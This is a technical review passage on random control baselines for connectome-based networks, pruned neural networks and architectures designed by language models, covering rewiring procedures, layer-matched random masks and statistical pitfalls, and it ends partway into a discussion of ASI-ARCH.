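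Average accuracy was 96.85% for ER, 96.85% for WS and 96.79% for BA. These similar scores are weak evidence that the wirings are equally good, because 3,000 of the 3,100 test images were negative, and labelling every image negative would score 96.77%. The networks did learn something, finding about 88 of the 100 positive cases, but the three models' averages on those cases were also close, differing by less than one image.

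## Rewired controls for networks copied from brain wiring

A connectome is a map of the connections between parts of a nervous system. For small animals, researchers trace individual neurons and synapses through electron microscope images. The FlyWire map of an adult fruit fly's brain has 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. Human connectomes are much coarser, with perhaps 80 or 90 brain regions and the strength of the link between each pair estimated from MRI scans.

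To build an artificial network from a connectome, researchers copy its connections and add details it lacks, such as how each neuron responds to its input. If the network does a task well, the reason may be that evolution found an unusually good arrangement of connections, or that any network with the same number of neurons and connections would do just as well. Because there is no search space to sample, researchers make random networks for comparison by shuffling the connectome's connections.

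### From loose to strict controls

The loosest control keeps only the numbers of neurons and connections and places the connections at random. This removes the hubs, which are neurons with far more partners than average, so a brain network might beat the control just because it has hubs.

Degree-preserving rewiring keeps them, because it only exchanges the receivers of two connections at a time. The program rejects any swap that would connect a neuron to itself or duplicate an existing connection. Each swap moves two connections, so after *S* accepted swaps in a network with *E* connections, the share that has never moved is about

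$$\left(1-\frac{2}{E}\right)^S \approx e^{-2S/E}.$$

One swap per connection leaves about 14% in place, and five leave almost none, although some of the original connections reappear by chance.

Two further restrictions make the control stricter. If each connection keeps its strength and its sender when it moves, every neuron keeps its total outgoing strength, but not its total incoming strength. If the program swaps two connections only when their senders share a cell type and their receivers share a cell type, the number of connections from each cell type to every other stays fixed.

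| Control | What it keeps | What could explain a remaining difference |
|---|---|---|
| Same size | Numbers of neurons and connections | Hubs or anything finer |
| Same degrees | Also each neuron's numbers of incoming and outgoing connections | Placement of strong connections, links between cell types or anything finer |
| Same degrees and weights | Also the set of strengths and each neuron's total outgoing strength | Incoming strength, links between cell types or anything finer |
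| Same cell-type blocks | Also the number of connections between each pair of cell types | Incoming strength or the exact wiring within the blocks |

A control has to scramble the layout of cell types to test whether that layout helps a network, so the strictest control isn't always the right one.

### Starting weights that suit only one wiring

Dhiman's comparison used flyvis, a model of the fly's visual system that comes with trained weights. The task was to tell which way an edge was moving. The table gives the control's value minus the fly network's, so a positive number means the fly network had lower error (loss) or lower average activity.

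| Starting weights | Control | Loss, 5 steps | Loss, 10 steps | Activity, 5 steps | Activity, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the fly's wiring | Same size | 0.184 | 0.058 | 1.206 | 0.640 |
| Random | Same size | −0.002 | −0.002 | 0.032 | 0.020 |
| Random | Same degrees | 0.000 | −0.002 | −0.011 | −0.009 |

The inherited weights explain the fly network's advantage in loss but don't fully explain its lower activity. When initialized with random weights, the fly network was still slightly less active than the loose control, but it was not less active than the degree-preserving control.

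However, five or ten training steps are too few to show whether the fly's wiring helps. The network has to predict two numbers, cos *θ* and sin *θ*, where *θ* is the direction of motion. Training used six evenly spaced directions, for which both numbers average zero. The best constant guess is therefore zero, and its average squared error is

$$\frac{\cos^2\theta + \sin^2\theta}{2} = 0.5.$$

After five steps from random weights, the mean loss was 0.516 for the fly network and 0.517 for five rewired networks. A constant guess would score about 0.5, so neither kind of network had learned to tell the directions apart. (The paper's formula adds the two squared errors, which would put a constant guess at 1. But standard software averages them, and the losses settle so close to 0.5 that the paper probably did too.) Even with trained starting weights, the fly network only reached 0.499 after ten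 steps. Its early lead of 0.184 arose because the control, at 0.698, was doing worse than a constant guess.

The rewiring was also incomplete. Dhiman made 250,000 swaps in a network with about 1.5 million connections, which by the formula above leaves roughly 72% of the connections untouched. This hardly matters for the comparison of losses, since the fully random control also tied with the fly network. It matters more for the comparison of activity, because the rewired network may be about as active as the fly network only because they share nearly three quarters of their connections.

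*When Does the Real Wiring Win?* (Liu, 2026) tested whether longer training removes the effect of inherited weights. Liu took trained weights from flyvis networks, which estimate motion in videos, and gave them to two altered versions of the networks. In one, every connection points the opposite way in space. This mirrored network should be almost as good as the original, and Liu computed a solution for it whose error was typically only 0.07 higher than the original's. The other version shuffles the connections' positions, which destroys the filters that neurons use to detect patterns. A fair test should therefore rank the mirrored network above the shuffled one.

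| Network | Error without retraining | After 2,000 steps | After 20,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly | 5.25 | 5.26 | 5.33 |
| Mirrored | 7.01 | 5.71 | 5.60 |
| Shuffled | 5.74 | 5.50 | 5.47 |

Predicting no motion gives an error of 5.77. The mirrored network came last at every stage, even though a much better solution existed for it. When Liu extended the training of one set of networks to 100,000 steps, their ranking depended on when in training they were compared.

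A simplified calculation suggests why the effect lasts so long. Near a network's best weights, the loss is roughly bowl-shaped. After *t* steps of gradient descent, the error left over from a bad starting point is

$$E(t) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \lambda_i (1-\eta\lambda_i)^{2t} d_i^2,$$

where *d<sub>i</sub>* is the distance from the inherited weights to the best ones in direction *i*, *λ<sub>i</sub>* is how sharply the loss curves in that direction, and *η* is the learning rate. If *ηλ* is 0.001, then 2,000 steps remove 98% of the error in that direction. If it is 0.00001, they remove only 4%. Liu did not measure the curvature in flyvis, so this remains a plausible explanation.

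Training every network from random weights would avoid the problem, but doing so is hard in this model. Liu tried training the fly network from scratch. After 20,000 steps it was barely better than predicting no motion, and after 250,000 steps its error was 5.59, worse than that of most of the published networks. Liu therefore left a full comparison with rewired networks to future work.

### Trained fly networks that beat rewired ones

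Other studies have trained connectome networks for long enough to do a task well, and some found a large advantage. Cho, Kang and Kim (2026), in *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks*, used a map of a male fly's central nervous system with 166,700 neurons and 25.6 million connections. Each connection has one trainable weight starting at a random value, so inherited weights can't explain the results. The controls had five accepted swaps per connection, which left only about 0.6% of the original connections.

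On additions with sums up to 100, the fly network got 92.8% of unseen problems right and the rewired networks got 67.9%. This comparison includes only three rewired graphs, and one of the fly network's four runs reached 78.8%.

The evidence from a language task is stronger. The network receives signals from two events on the fly's legs, such as strong pressure followed by weak movement, and has to match them to a sentence that gives the right order. The fly network scored 71.4%, while twenty rewired networks averaged 46.6% and the best of them reached 58.9%. The fly network's score is about 3.5 standard deviations above the rewired mean, and its permutation p-value of 1/21 is the lowest possible with 20 controls. When Cho and colleagues moved the neurons that receive words and produce answers, the fly network still scored higher on average, with 61.6% against 44.2% over four placements. However,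 they chose their training settings during earlier development. If they did so with the fly's wiring, the settings may favour it.

The result shows that some property other than degrees matters in this network, but it doesn't identify which one. In the fly's wiring, 30% of connections have a partner running in the opposite direction, compared with about 0.5% in the rewired networks. The shortest routes from sensory neurons to output neurons average 2.55 steps in the fly's wiring and 1.38 in the rewired networks. An artificial network with as many two-way connections as the fly's might do equally well. Cho and colleagues suggest testing controls that keep such properties.

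In *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a network with the wiring of a fly's brain controls a simulated fly's body. The main comparison changes two things at once. The fly network's connections have strengths based on synapse counts, with a plus or minus sign for excitation or inhibition, while all the rewired network's connections have a strength of one. An additional experiment in the paper gives the fly network equal strengths too, which makes a fairer comparison possible. These are the errors in the simulated fly's orientation, in degrees:

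| Network | Straight, 2 cm/s | Straight, 3 cm/s | Moderate turn | Sharp turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly wiring, real strengths | 4.96 | 5.57 | 6.36 | 8.29 |
| Fly wiring, equal strengths | 4.91 | 5.90 | 6.93 | 11.00 |
| Rewired, equal strengths | 7.84 | 7.77 | 9.72 | 13.55 |

In the sharp turn, the fly network's advantage shrank from 5.3 degrees to 2.6 when both networks had equal connection strengths, so about half of the published gap came from the strengths and signs. In straight walking, the strengths made little difference, and the fly's wiring still performed clearly better.

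The remaining lead is larger than the variation between training runs, but Jin and colleagues describe only one rewired graph, which may have been unusually weak. The 20 rewired networks in Cho and colleagues' language task ranged from 37.0% to 58.9%, so a single network can be unrepresentative.

### Shortcuts from smell to movement

Rewiring can also give a control an advantage that the brain lacks. In *Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison*, Park (2026) used a compressed fly connectome as the brain of simulated foraging animals. Populations of 512 animals evolved for 600 generations, some with the fly's wiring and others with randomised wiring. Near the end, animals with degree-preserving rewiring were ahead by 0.20 fitness units, but Park found no detectable difference in fitness averaged over the whole run, the planned main measure.

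The rewired networks' late advantage came from direct connections from the smell neurons to the neurons that send movement commands to the body. Such connections are useful to a foraging animal. In the connectome, only 0.012% of the smell neurons' output takes this direct route. The swaps, which ignore what neurons do, raised that share to about 10.6%.

Park therefore made controls that keep every connection leaving a sensory group or entering a motor group and shuffle only the interior connections. The median difference between the connectome and these controls was 0.002 with degree-preserving swaps and −0.074 with a looser shuffle. Both 90% intervals lay within the equivalence margin of 0.10 that Park had set. This equivalence holds for averages over four simulated environments but not for each environment separately.

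Park then added the shortcuts to the connectome itself, which raised its fitness by 0.44, with an improvement in all ten seeds. Rewiring the same boundary connections without creating shortcuts changed fitness by only 0.007. This is strong evidence that the shortcuts caused the controls' advantage, because adding them to the connectome removed its disadvantage.

In Cho and colleagues' experiments, rewiring also shortened the routes from sensory to output neurons, but the rewired networks did worse. Perhaps short routes help an animal react to a smell but don't help a network remember the order of two events.

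### Tuning the model until the real wiring works

A connectome does not show how excitable each type of neuron is or how quickly its synapses change. Modellers have to choose these settings and often adjust them until the network with the real wiring works. If the rewired controls use the same settings, the comparison has the same flaw as comparing two networks using a training recipe tuned on only one of them.

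Liu measured how accurately a model of the fly's learning centre remembers smells, and compared three ways of choosing the settings. The columns below show the real wiring's lead in accuracy over a shuffled control. In the first, both networks use settings under which the real wiring works. In the second, each network uses its own best settings. In the third, each uses its best settings among those that agree with biological measurements.

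| Feature of the wiring | Settings chosen for the real wiring | Each network's best settings | Best settings within the measured range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate dopamine pathways for reward and punishment | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Output connections of the Kenyon cells | 0.09 | 0.09 | −0.09 |

The advantage of separate dopamine pathways remains under every rewiring procedure, as does a result about the circuit that tracks which way the fly is facing. The model of that circuit could hold a direction in memory under 42% of 400 settings with the real wiring, but never with degree-preserving rewiring.

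The result for the Kenyon cells, the most numerous neurons in the learning centre, reverses depending on what share of the active cells belongs to one particular subtype. When the model is tuned until the real wiring works, that share comes out low, but brain imaging suggests it is about 44%. Near that value, the real wiring learned the task in only 1 of 120 settings. Flies do learn smells, so the model probably lacks something important, and its failure is only weak evidence against the fly's wiring.

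Choosing settings on one side can create a lead even between equally good wirings. Under a bell-curve approximation, if researchers keep only the settings where one network's score passes a threshold, that network's expected false lead is

$$\sigma(1-\rho)\lambda.$$

Here *σ* is the standard deviation of the scores across settings, *ρ* is the correlation between the two networks' scores, and *λ* depends on how strict the threshold is. The value of *λ* is 0.80 if researchers keep the best half of the settings and 1.75 if they keep the best tenth. With *σ* = 0.1 and *ρ* = 0.5, the false lead is 0.04 in the first case and 0.09 in the second.

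Liu measured this bias by labelling one shuffled network as "real" and comparing it with others shuffled in the same way. The largest false lead was 0.18, for a direction-circuit control that the true wiring had beaten by 0.42. A large part of the 0.42 lead could therefore come from the choice of settings. Any team that already has several rewired controls can run the same check.

### Separating wiring from the placement of strong connections

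Work on human connectomes has mostly avoided the problem of training by leaving the brain network fixed. Yadav, Sinha and Stender (2024), in *Evolution beats random chance*, explain the method, called reservoir computing. A signal *u*(*t*) enters a network of connected nodes, the reservoir, whose state *r*(*t*) changes at each time step:

$$r(t+1) = (1-\alpha)\,r(t) + \alpha \tanh\big(W r(t) + W_{in}u(t)\big), \qquad y(t) = W_{out}\,r(t)$$

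The matrix *W* holds the reservoir's connections, *W<sub>in</sub>* feeds in the signal, and *α* controls how quickly old activity fades. Researchers train only the output weights *W<sub>out</sub>*, usually with a single regression. The reservoir's wiring is normally random, so replacing it with a connectome directly tests the brain's structure.

In 2021, Suárez and colleagues reported that a human connectome beat 1,000 rewired versions at remembering past inputs when the network was on the boundary between stable and chaotic activity. The rewired versions won when activity was clearly stable or chaotic, unless the comparison penalized long connections.

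*Is Newborn Wiring Special?* measures how much of such an advantage comes from the wiring and how much from the placement of strong connections, since rewiring changes both. To separate the two, the team also tested the brain's own wiring with its strengths redistributed by the same rule as in the controls. Let *s* be the brain network's score, *s̄* its average score after redistribution, and *μ* and *σ* the mean and standard deviation of the controls' scores. Adding and subtracting *s̄* splits the z-score into two parts:

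$$\frac{s-\mu}{\sigma} = \underbrace{\frac{\bar{s}-\mu}{\sigma}}_{\text{wiring}} + \underbrace{\frac{s-\bar{s}}{\sigma}}_{\text{placement of strengths}}$$

Suppose the controls average 70 points with a standard deviation of 2, the brain network scores 76, and the brain's wiring with redistributed connection strengths averages 73. The brain network's z-score is 3, of which 1.5 comes from the wiring and 1.5 from where the strong connections are. The 73 must be an average over many redistributions, because a single one can shift the result by about one standard deviation. The team used at least 25.

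They applied this to the connectomes of 200 adults, on a task that requires memory of the last ten inputs. With strengths redistributed at random, the average z-score fell from 0.98 to 0.70 once only the wiring counted. The placement of strengths thus accounted for 28% of the apparent advantage. Its share depends heavily on the redistribution rule:

| How the controls get their strengths | Share due to placement | Remaining wiring effect (z) |
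|---|---|---|
| At random | 28% | 0.70 |
| So that each region's total strength stays nearly the same | 56% | 1.31 |
| Strongest connections between the strongest regions | 75% | 2.63 |

A small wiring effect remains in all three cases. The shares also vary with how strongly the reservoir amplifies its activity. In the most strongly damped networks tested, the full z-score was only 0.02 although the wiring effect was 0.27, so the placement of strengths masked an advantage from the wiring.

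Damicelli and colleagues had already avoided the confusion by drawing connection strengths for brain networks and random networks from the same distribution and averaging over many draws. They found that random wiring did about as well as brain wiring.

The wiring effect was larger in newborns, averaging 2.28 across 524 infants with randomly redistributed strengths. Pregnancy length explained less than 2% of the variation. The infants and adults had different scans and brain maps, so the difference doesn't show that the effect shrinks with age.

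The newborn advantage also isn't specific to brains. Compared with degree-preserving controls, Watts-Strogatz graphs with the same size, strengths and number of connections had a wiring effect 0.89 higher than the newborn networks. The two effects were about equal when the controls also kept each region's total strength. The 0.89 difference is hard to interpret because connections are spread much more evenly across nodes in the Watts-Strogatz graphs, and infants whose networks had more evenly spread connections also tended to have larger effects.

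These graphs combine tightly connected neighbourhoods with short routes across the network. When the team made the generator random enough to remove this combination, the wiring effect fell from 3.18 to 0.08. A connectome may therefore outperform its rewired versions because of a general property that a simple generator can reproduce. Neither Jin and colleagues nor Cho and colleagues tested such graphs for comparison.

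The newborn result also depends on the regression's penalty on large output weights, which the team set close to zero. In a test on five infants born at term, the wiring effect against degree-preserving controls fell from 2.38 to 0.10 as the team increased the penalty. The effect fell less against the controls that keep each region's total strength.

### Overall response and routing in the fly larva

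A connectome's exact wiring may shape a network's activity even if it doesn't improve a task score. *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* tests this with 2,825 neurons from a fly larva. The study feeds random signals into the fixed network through 80 input neurons and measures its response. "Amplification" in the table is the largest possible increase in activity in one step, relative to the network's long-run growth rate.

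| Wiring | Amplification | Share of neurons active |
|---|---|---|
| Random, same size | 2.08 | 100% |
| Same degrees and weights (1,000 networks) | 1.31 | 66.8% |
| Same cell-type blocks (1,000 networks) | – | 39.2% |
| Fly larva | 1.33 | 19.9% |

The controls with the same degrees and weights reproduce the larva's amplification almost exactly. This match is partly due to how the controls are constructed, because they keep each neuron's total outgoing strength, which limits how much the network can amplify a signal.

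In the larva, signals stay within a fifth of the network, mostly in areas that process smell, while in the controls they reach two thirds of it. The larva's network has fewer active neurons than the fully random network. Degrees and weights account for 41% of that reduction, cell-type blocks for 34%, and finer details for 24%.

Some of those finer details may be differences in incoming strength, which neither set of rewired controls keeps. Restoring incoming strength in a network with the same degrees recovered about 37% of the confinement, though in a partly different set of neurons. A control that keeps both incoming strength and cell-type blocks would show how much of the confinement depends on the exact connections. The study doesn't include a task, so these results don't show that the larva's wiring is better for any task.

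The study also withdrew a finding about the lateral horn, a region that processes smells. The region had looked unusual in the network's leading modes, the patterns of activity that fade most slowly. Its share of the first mode was 18.8 standard deviations from the average of the rewired controls. But of 1,000 random sets of 201 neurons, the number in the lateral horn, 5% had deviations above 42, so 18.8 was unremarkable for a set of that size.

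A claim about the calyx, the input area of the larva's learning centre, failed for a different reason. The claim was that its wiring spreads smell signals over more dimensions than rewired versions do, but only the best of three seeds, which scored 1.54, beat all 30 rewired versions. The average across seeds was 1.42, well within the range of the controls, which had a mean of 1.37 and a standard deviation of 0.08.

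The learning centre as a whole did pass the size-matched test. It accounts for 44% of the four leading modes, measured by how much weight neurons have in driving them, compared with an average of 21% in the rewired networks. Only 4.7% of random sets of the same size fell outside the range of the rewired controls.

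## Random masks as controls for pruned networks

Pruning takes its sparse wiring from a larger artificial network instead of a brain, removing most of the weights while trying to preserve accuracy. This is a search, because a network with *d* weights contains 2<sup>*d*</sup> smaller ones, one for each choice of weights to keep. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Small LLMs*, trace the comparison with architecture search to a 2019 study led by Zhuang Liu. When that team pruned whole channels from image networks, the result was no better than the same small architecture trained from scratch, so the benefit of pruning there came from the architecture it found rather than the weights it kept.

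### Two kinds of random mask

A mask has a 1 for each weight that is kept and a 0 for each weight that is removed, and the pruned network uses each weight multiplied by its mask entry. Sparsity is the share of zeros in the mask. Most pruning methods score every weight and remove those with the lowest scores, assuming that the scores identify the important connections. But a method may only have found a suitable number of weights to keep in each layer, in which case other connections in the same layers would work just as well.

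Suppose a network has one layer of 10,000 weights and one of 100,000, and a method cuts them to 11,000 in total. Two random masks of the same size could serve as controls:

| Mask | Kept in the small layer | Kept in the large layer | Expected overlap with the method's mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning method | 5,000 (50%) | 6,000 (6%) | – |
| Uniform random | 1,000 (10%) | 10,000 (10%) | 10% |
| Layer-matched random | 5,000 (50%) | 6,000 (6%) | 26% |

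The uniform mask matches only the total parameter count, so it may do worse because the small layer has too few weights left. The layer-matched mask differs from the method's mask only in the positions of the surviving weights, so only this control isolates the choice of connections. Researchers usually make one by shuffling the method's mask within each layer. In a convolutional network, this also preserves the number of multiply-adds, because all the weights in a layer process the same number of image positions. Degree-preserving rewiring would be stricter because it also fixes how many connections each neuron keeps.

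A tie between a pruned network and its shuffled control means little if their masks are nearly the same. When a method keeps 80% of every layer, a shuffled mask shares 80% of its connections with the original, so the two networks may perform alike even if it matters which connections are kept. The control is more informative at high sparsity, where the masks overlap less.

### Pruning before training

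Pruning a network before training could save much of the training computation. *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2020) tested four ways to do so. Magnitude pruning removes the weights closest to zero. SNIP multiplies each weight by its gradient to estimate how much the loss depends on it. GraSP tries to preserve the gradients that drive training, and SynFlow favours weights on strong paths from input to output. The team pruned four image networks and trained each pruned version with three or five random seeds.

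SNIP and SynFlow look impressive next to uniform random masks. The table shows the highest sparsity at which two of the networks still reached their full accuracy:

| Network | Uniform random | SynFlow | SNIP | Magnitude pruning after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 20% | 59% | 59% | 93.1% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny-ImageNet | 20% | 79% | 89.3% | 96.5% |

When Frankle and colleagues shuffled the masks within each layer, none of the four pruning methods lost accuracy. Their lead over uniform masks therefore came from how many weights they kept in each layer. GraSP did equally well even when the team kept the weights that GraSP scored as least useful.

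Magnitude pruning keeps the largest weights. Before training, the weights are random numbers, so the largest ones are a random selection within each layer. But starting weights are more spread out in some layers than in others. If one layer's standard deviation is twice another's, a cut-off that keeps 5% of the narrower layer keeps 33% of the wider one. Magnitude pruning thus keeps a larger share of some layers than of others without identifying any important connection. When the team gave every layer the same spread, magnitude pruning did no better than uniform random pruning.

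Singh and Liu (2021), in *Why is Pruning at Initialization Immune to Reinitializing and Shuffling?*, looked for a more general explanation and found that shuffling hardly changes the distribution of the surviving weights' values within a layer. That fits the result but doesn't prove that the similar distributions cause it.

For SynFlow, shuffling improved accuracy at extreme sparsities on two of the networks, so the positions SynFlow chose there were worse than random ones. SynFlow often removes every connection of a neuron. In ResNet-18 at 96.5% sparsity, it eliminated 69% of the neurons, and shuffling reduced that share to 3.5%. A control that kept each neuron's number of connections would have hidden the problem, because the same neurons would still have had no connections.

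Su and colleagues (2020), in *Sanity-Checking Pruning Methods*, also found that rearranging such masks within layers did no harm. They then dropped the scores, used a simple rule to set the share of weights to keep in each layer, and chose the positions at random. These "random tickets" matched or beat the existing methods for pruning before training, so a good pruned network doesn't need the scores. But only the rearranged masks isolate the effect of the positions, because the random tickets also had different layer shares from the methods they were compared with.

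### What the layer shares are worth

Earlier studies disagreed about how good random pruning is. In some, a random network matched the full one with 20% of its weights, and in others it needed about 80%. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Random Pruning*, suspected that network size and layer shares were responsible. They drew all positions at random and varied the other two. One of their rules, ERK, keeps a share of each convolutional layer proportional to

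$$\frac{n_{in} + n_{out} + w + h}{n_{in} \times n_{out} \times w \times h},$$

where *n<sub>in</sub>* and *n<sub>out</sub>* are the numbers of input and output channels and *w* and *h* are the filter's width and height. With 3×3 filters, a layer with 16 channels on each side keeps a share 4.5 times as large as one with 64. Another rule copies SNIP's layer shares but discards its positions. These are the accuracies in percent:

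| Network and dataset | Sparsity | Random, ERK shares | Random, SNIP shares | Unpruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 50% | 91.57 | 91.86 | 92.37 |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 50% | 93.46 | 93.27 | 93.34 |
| Wide ResNet-50, ImageNet | 60% | 76.28 | 77.55 | 78.11 |
| Wide ResNet-50, ImageNet | 85% | 68.93 | 73.48 | 78.11 |

On CIFAR-10, random pruning lowers the small network's accuracy by half a point or more and leaves the large network's essentially unchanged. On ImageNet at 85% sparsity, the two random masks differ by 4.6 points. Researchers who compared SNIP with a random ERK mask could therefore credit SNIP's choice of connections with a gain that random positions also achieve.

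Part of the 4.6 points may come from extra computation. With SNIP's shares, a randomly pruned Wide ResNet-50 beat an unpruned ResNet-50 with the same parameter count by 2 points, but the pruned network used twice as many multiply-adds.

Two of Liu and colleagues' stronger claims need qualifying. They report that a randomly pruned Wide ResNet-50 can outperform the unpruned one on ImageNet, but they trained the pruned networks for 100 epochs and the unpruned ones for 90, which could explain a small lead. They also write that random pruning with ERK outperforms SNIP and GraSP. That comparison uses the share of weights SNIP and GraSP keep in each layer but chooses which weights to keep at random, so it doesn't test the methods' own masks.

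### Picking the best of 500 random masks

A single random mask may perform poorly by chance, so Farahani (2024), in *Random Search as a Baseline for Sparse Neural Network Architecture Search*, searched for a good one. The masks switch off whole neurons in a Wide ResNet, with the same share removed from every layer. The search draws 100 masks, scores each untrained network on a batch of CIFAR-10 validation images, and keeps the best mask for the next round, along with 99 new ones. After five rounds and about 500 masks, the network with the best mask is trained normally. Farahani tried four sparsities from 20% to 80%, with five runs each, and the networks found by the search were no more accurate than those with random masks.

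This suggests that the score was uninformative, not that all masks are equally good, since the search never used a trained network. The score could still correlate weakly with final accuracy. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of 500 lies about 3 standard deviations above the average, so picking it should raise final accuracy by about 3*ρ* standard deviations, where *ρ* is the score's correlation with final accuracy. With five runs per side, a test reliably detects only differences of at least 2 standard deviations, so a test at one sparsity could miss a correlation of 0.6. Ties at all four sparsities make a correlation that strong unlikely.

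### Where the positions matter

Shuffling a mask hurts accuracy when the mask comes from a trained network. Frankle and colleagues trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, removed the smallest weights and trained it again. The network kept its full accuracy with as few as 26% of its weights (73.8% sparsity), but it needed 51% (49% sparsity) when the mask was shuffled.

To find out when positions start to matter, the team also pruned at different points during training. With magnitude pruning, shuffling began to reduce accuracy after about 13 of 160 epochs on ResNet-20 and 26 of 160 on VGG-16. SNIP behaved similarly. Magnitude and SNIP scores can therefore be useful, but only after the weights have had some training. GraSP remained mostly insensitive to shuffling throughout.

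In rewinding, researchers train the full network, use the final weights to choose the mask, reset the surviving weights to their values from early in training, and train again. With weights from less than three epochs into training, ResNet-20 reached about the same accuracy as with ordinary pruning after training. Magnitude pruning at that early point did worse, and caught up only when it was delayed until about epoch 64. Both networks started from the same partly trained weights, so the difference came from the mask, although the two masks differ in how many weights they keep in each layer as well as which ones. If researchers instead rewind all the way to the untrained weights, accuracy is lower and shuffling the mask doesn't reduce it further.

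Su and colleagues found one method that passed their checks, learning-rate rewinding, which keeps the trained weights and restarts only the learning-rate schedule. Their test shuffled the values of the surviving weights but kept their positions fixed, so it shows that the inherited values matter.

It may also be possible to find good mask positions before training. *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (2025) treats the choice of mask as an optimisation problem. On ResNet-20, its masks consistently beat the same masks shuffled within each layer, especially at high sparsity. The result covers only one small network, but it suggests that the failures in 2020 came from the scores those methods used rather than from a general limit on early pruning.

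### Pruned language models

Language models are usually pruned after training because training them takes so much computation. Results from image networks therefore suggest that the positions of the remaining weights should matter. Recent studies mostly support this, but their main comparisons use controls other than a layer-matched random mask.

*Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) removes attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between words, to stop models from reciting their training text. As a control, it removes the same number of heads at random and averages the results over five draws. Random removal cut GPT-2-XL's accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage from 61% to 20%, while targeted removal preserved much more of the model's ability. The choice of heads clearly matters, but the control matches only the total number removed, as a uniform mask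 does, so some of the damage may come from removing too many heads in a critical layer.

The same concern applies to *GroupMask* (2026), which learns which groups of 256 weights to remove and keeps very different shares in different parts of the model. A fair random control would have to keep as many groups in each weight matrix as the learned mask does.

Wagner, Roux and colleagues (2025), in *A Free Lunch in LLM Compression*, avoid differences in layer shares by keeping exactly two of every four consecutive weights. They compare magnitude pruning with Wanda, which multiplies a weight's size by the strength of its input. They also test each mask after "reconstruction", which adjusts the surviving weights, one part of the model at a time, until its activity resembles the original's. The table gives average accuracy in percent on seven tasks:

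| Model | Magnitude | Wanda | Magnitude, reconstructed | Wanda, reconstructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 33.3 | 36.8 | 39.3 | 43.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 41.2 | 59.2 | 61.5 | 61.5 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 49.9 | 53.7 | 53.5 | 56.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 51.1 | 69.3 | 69.0 | 69.9 |

Without reconstruction, the choice of which weights to prune makes an 18-point difference in the two larger Qwen models. Reconstruction removes nearly all of that difference. Wagner and colleagues conclude that mask selection becomes negligible, but this is too strong for LLaMA-2-13B, where Wanda still leads magnitude pruning by 3 points. Magnitude pruning also isn't random, so a tie between it and Wanda doesn't show that an arbitrary mask would do as well.

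Xu and colleagues ran the reverse test, keeping the mask and replacing the weights. They pruned half the weights of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with four different sparse masks, two from Wanda and two from another method, SparseGPT. They then trained networks with the same four masks from random weights on 50 billion tokens, and average accuracy was between 61.5% and 62.1%. With inherited weights and the same 50 billion tokens of further training, it was between 66.7% and 68.1%. The choice among these masks therefore seems to make little difference when the weights start from scratch, much as in the image networks pruned before training. Inheriting the weights adds about 5 points, but most of that gain disappears if the networks trained from scratch also get the 200 billion tokens that the original model was trained on.

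A direct test would be simple for masks that keep two of every four weights. To make a random control, researchers would choose one of the six possible pairs at random in each group of four, then apply the same reconstruction as for the tested mask. Wagner and colleagues needed 1.4 hours on one GPU to reconstruct an 8-billion-parameter model pruned by half. At that rate, 19 random masks, the minimum for a permutation p-value of 0.05, would take about 27 hours.

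## Random controls for architectures written by language models

Masks, cells in a search space and rewirings of a connectome are easy to sample at random because each comes from a known set of possibilities. A language model that designs a network by writing its code can write any program, so there is no such set to sample from, and programs assembled from random pieces of code almost never run.

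The nearest substitute for a uniform draw is to sample from the model itself. Researchers can give it the same prompt many times and train the architectures it writes. These samples are random, but they draw on many designs that work, because the model learned from published code. A search therefore has to find better architectures than the model writes without it.

### Four controls

| Control | What it shares with the full search | What an advantage over it shows |
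|---|---|---|
| Independent proposals | Model, prompt and starting network | Feedback from past results helps |
| Randomly chosen parents | Also earlier designs in the prompt, picked regardless of their scores | Building on the best designs helps |
| Random recombination | The modules the model wrote | Choosing the combination helps |
| Random search in a hand-written grammar | Training and number of candidates | The model contributes something, perhaps only its knowledge of published designs |

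A grammar is a set of rules for building networks out of basic operations. For the first two controls, the gain splits into three parts:

$$s_{full}-s_0 = (s_{ind}-s_0) + (s_{par}-s_{ind}) + (s_{full}-s_{par})$$

Here *s*₀ is the starting network's score, and the others are the best scores from independent proposals, random parents and the full search. If the four scores are 50, 53, 54 and 54.5, then 3 of the 4.5 points gained come from the model's knowledge and from having many attempts. Seeing earlier designs adds 1 point, and picking the best ones to build on adds 0.5.

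Every control needs the same compute and limit on network size, because writing a larger network is an easy way to raise the score. Researchers also have to decide how to count code that fails to run, because a method whose code fails more often ends up with fewer trained networks from the same number of attempts.

The random control also has to start from the same point as the language model. *When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?* (2026) attributes a language model's apparent tuning advantage to the good default settings it started from. Ordinary search from the same defaults caught up within a few evaluations and then overtook the model.

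When the options form a list, a random number generator is a better control than a language model. *A Multi-Agent LLM System for Automated Tuning of Specialized Neural Network Models* (2026) describes a baseline that asks a model to sample uniformly from a catalogue in independent calls. Making the calls independent removes feedback but doesn't guarantee that the model's choices are uniform.

### ASI-ARCH

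*Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known claim of this kind. Their system, ASI-ARCH, designs linear attention models, whose computation grows in proportion to the length of the text rather than with its square. It starts from DeltaNet, a human-designed model. In each cycle, language models read earlier designs and their results, retrieve ideas from about 100 papers, write a new layer, train it and analyse the outcome.

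| Stage | Parameters | Architectures |
|---|---|---|
| Trained in the search | 20 million | 1,773 |
| Passed the filters and beat DeltaNet | 20 million | 1,350 |
| Selected for larger training | 340 million | about 150 |
| Reported as state of the art | 340 million | 105 |
| Final evaluation | 1.3 billion | 5 |

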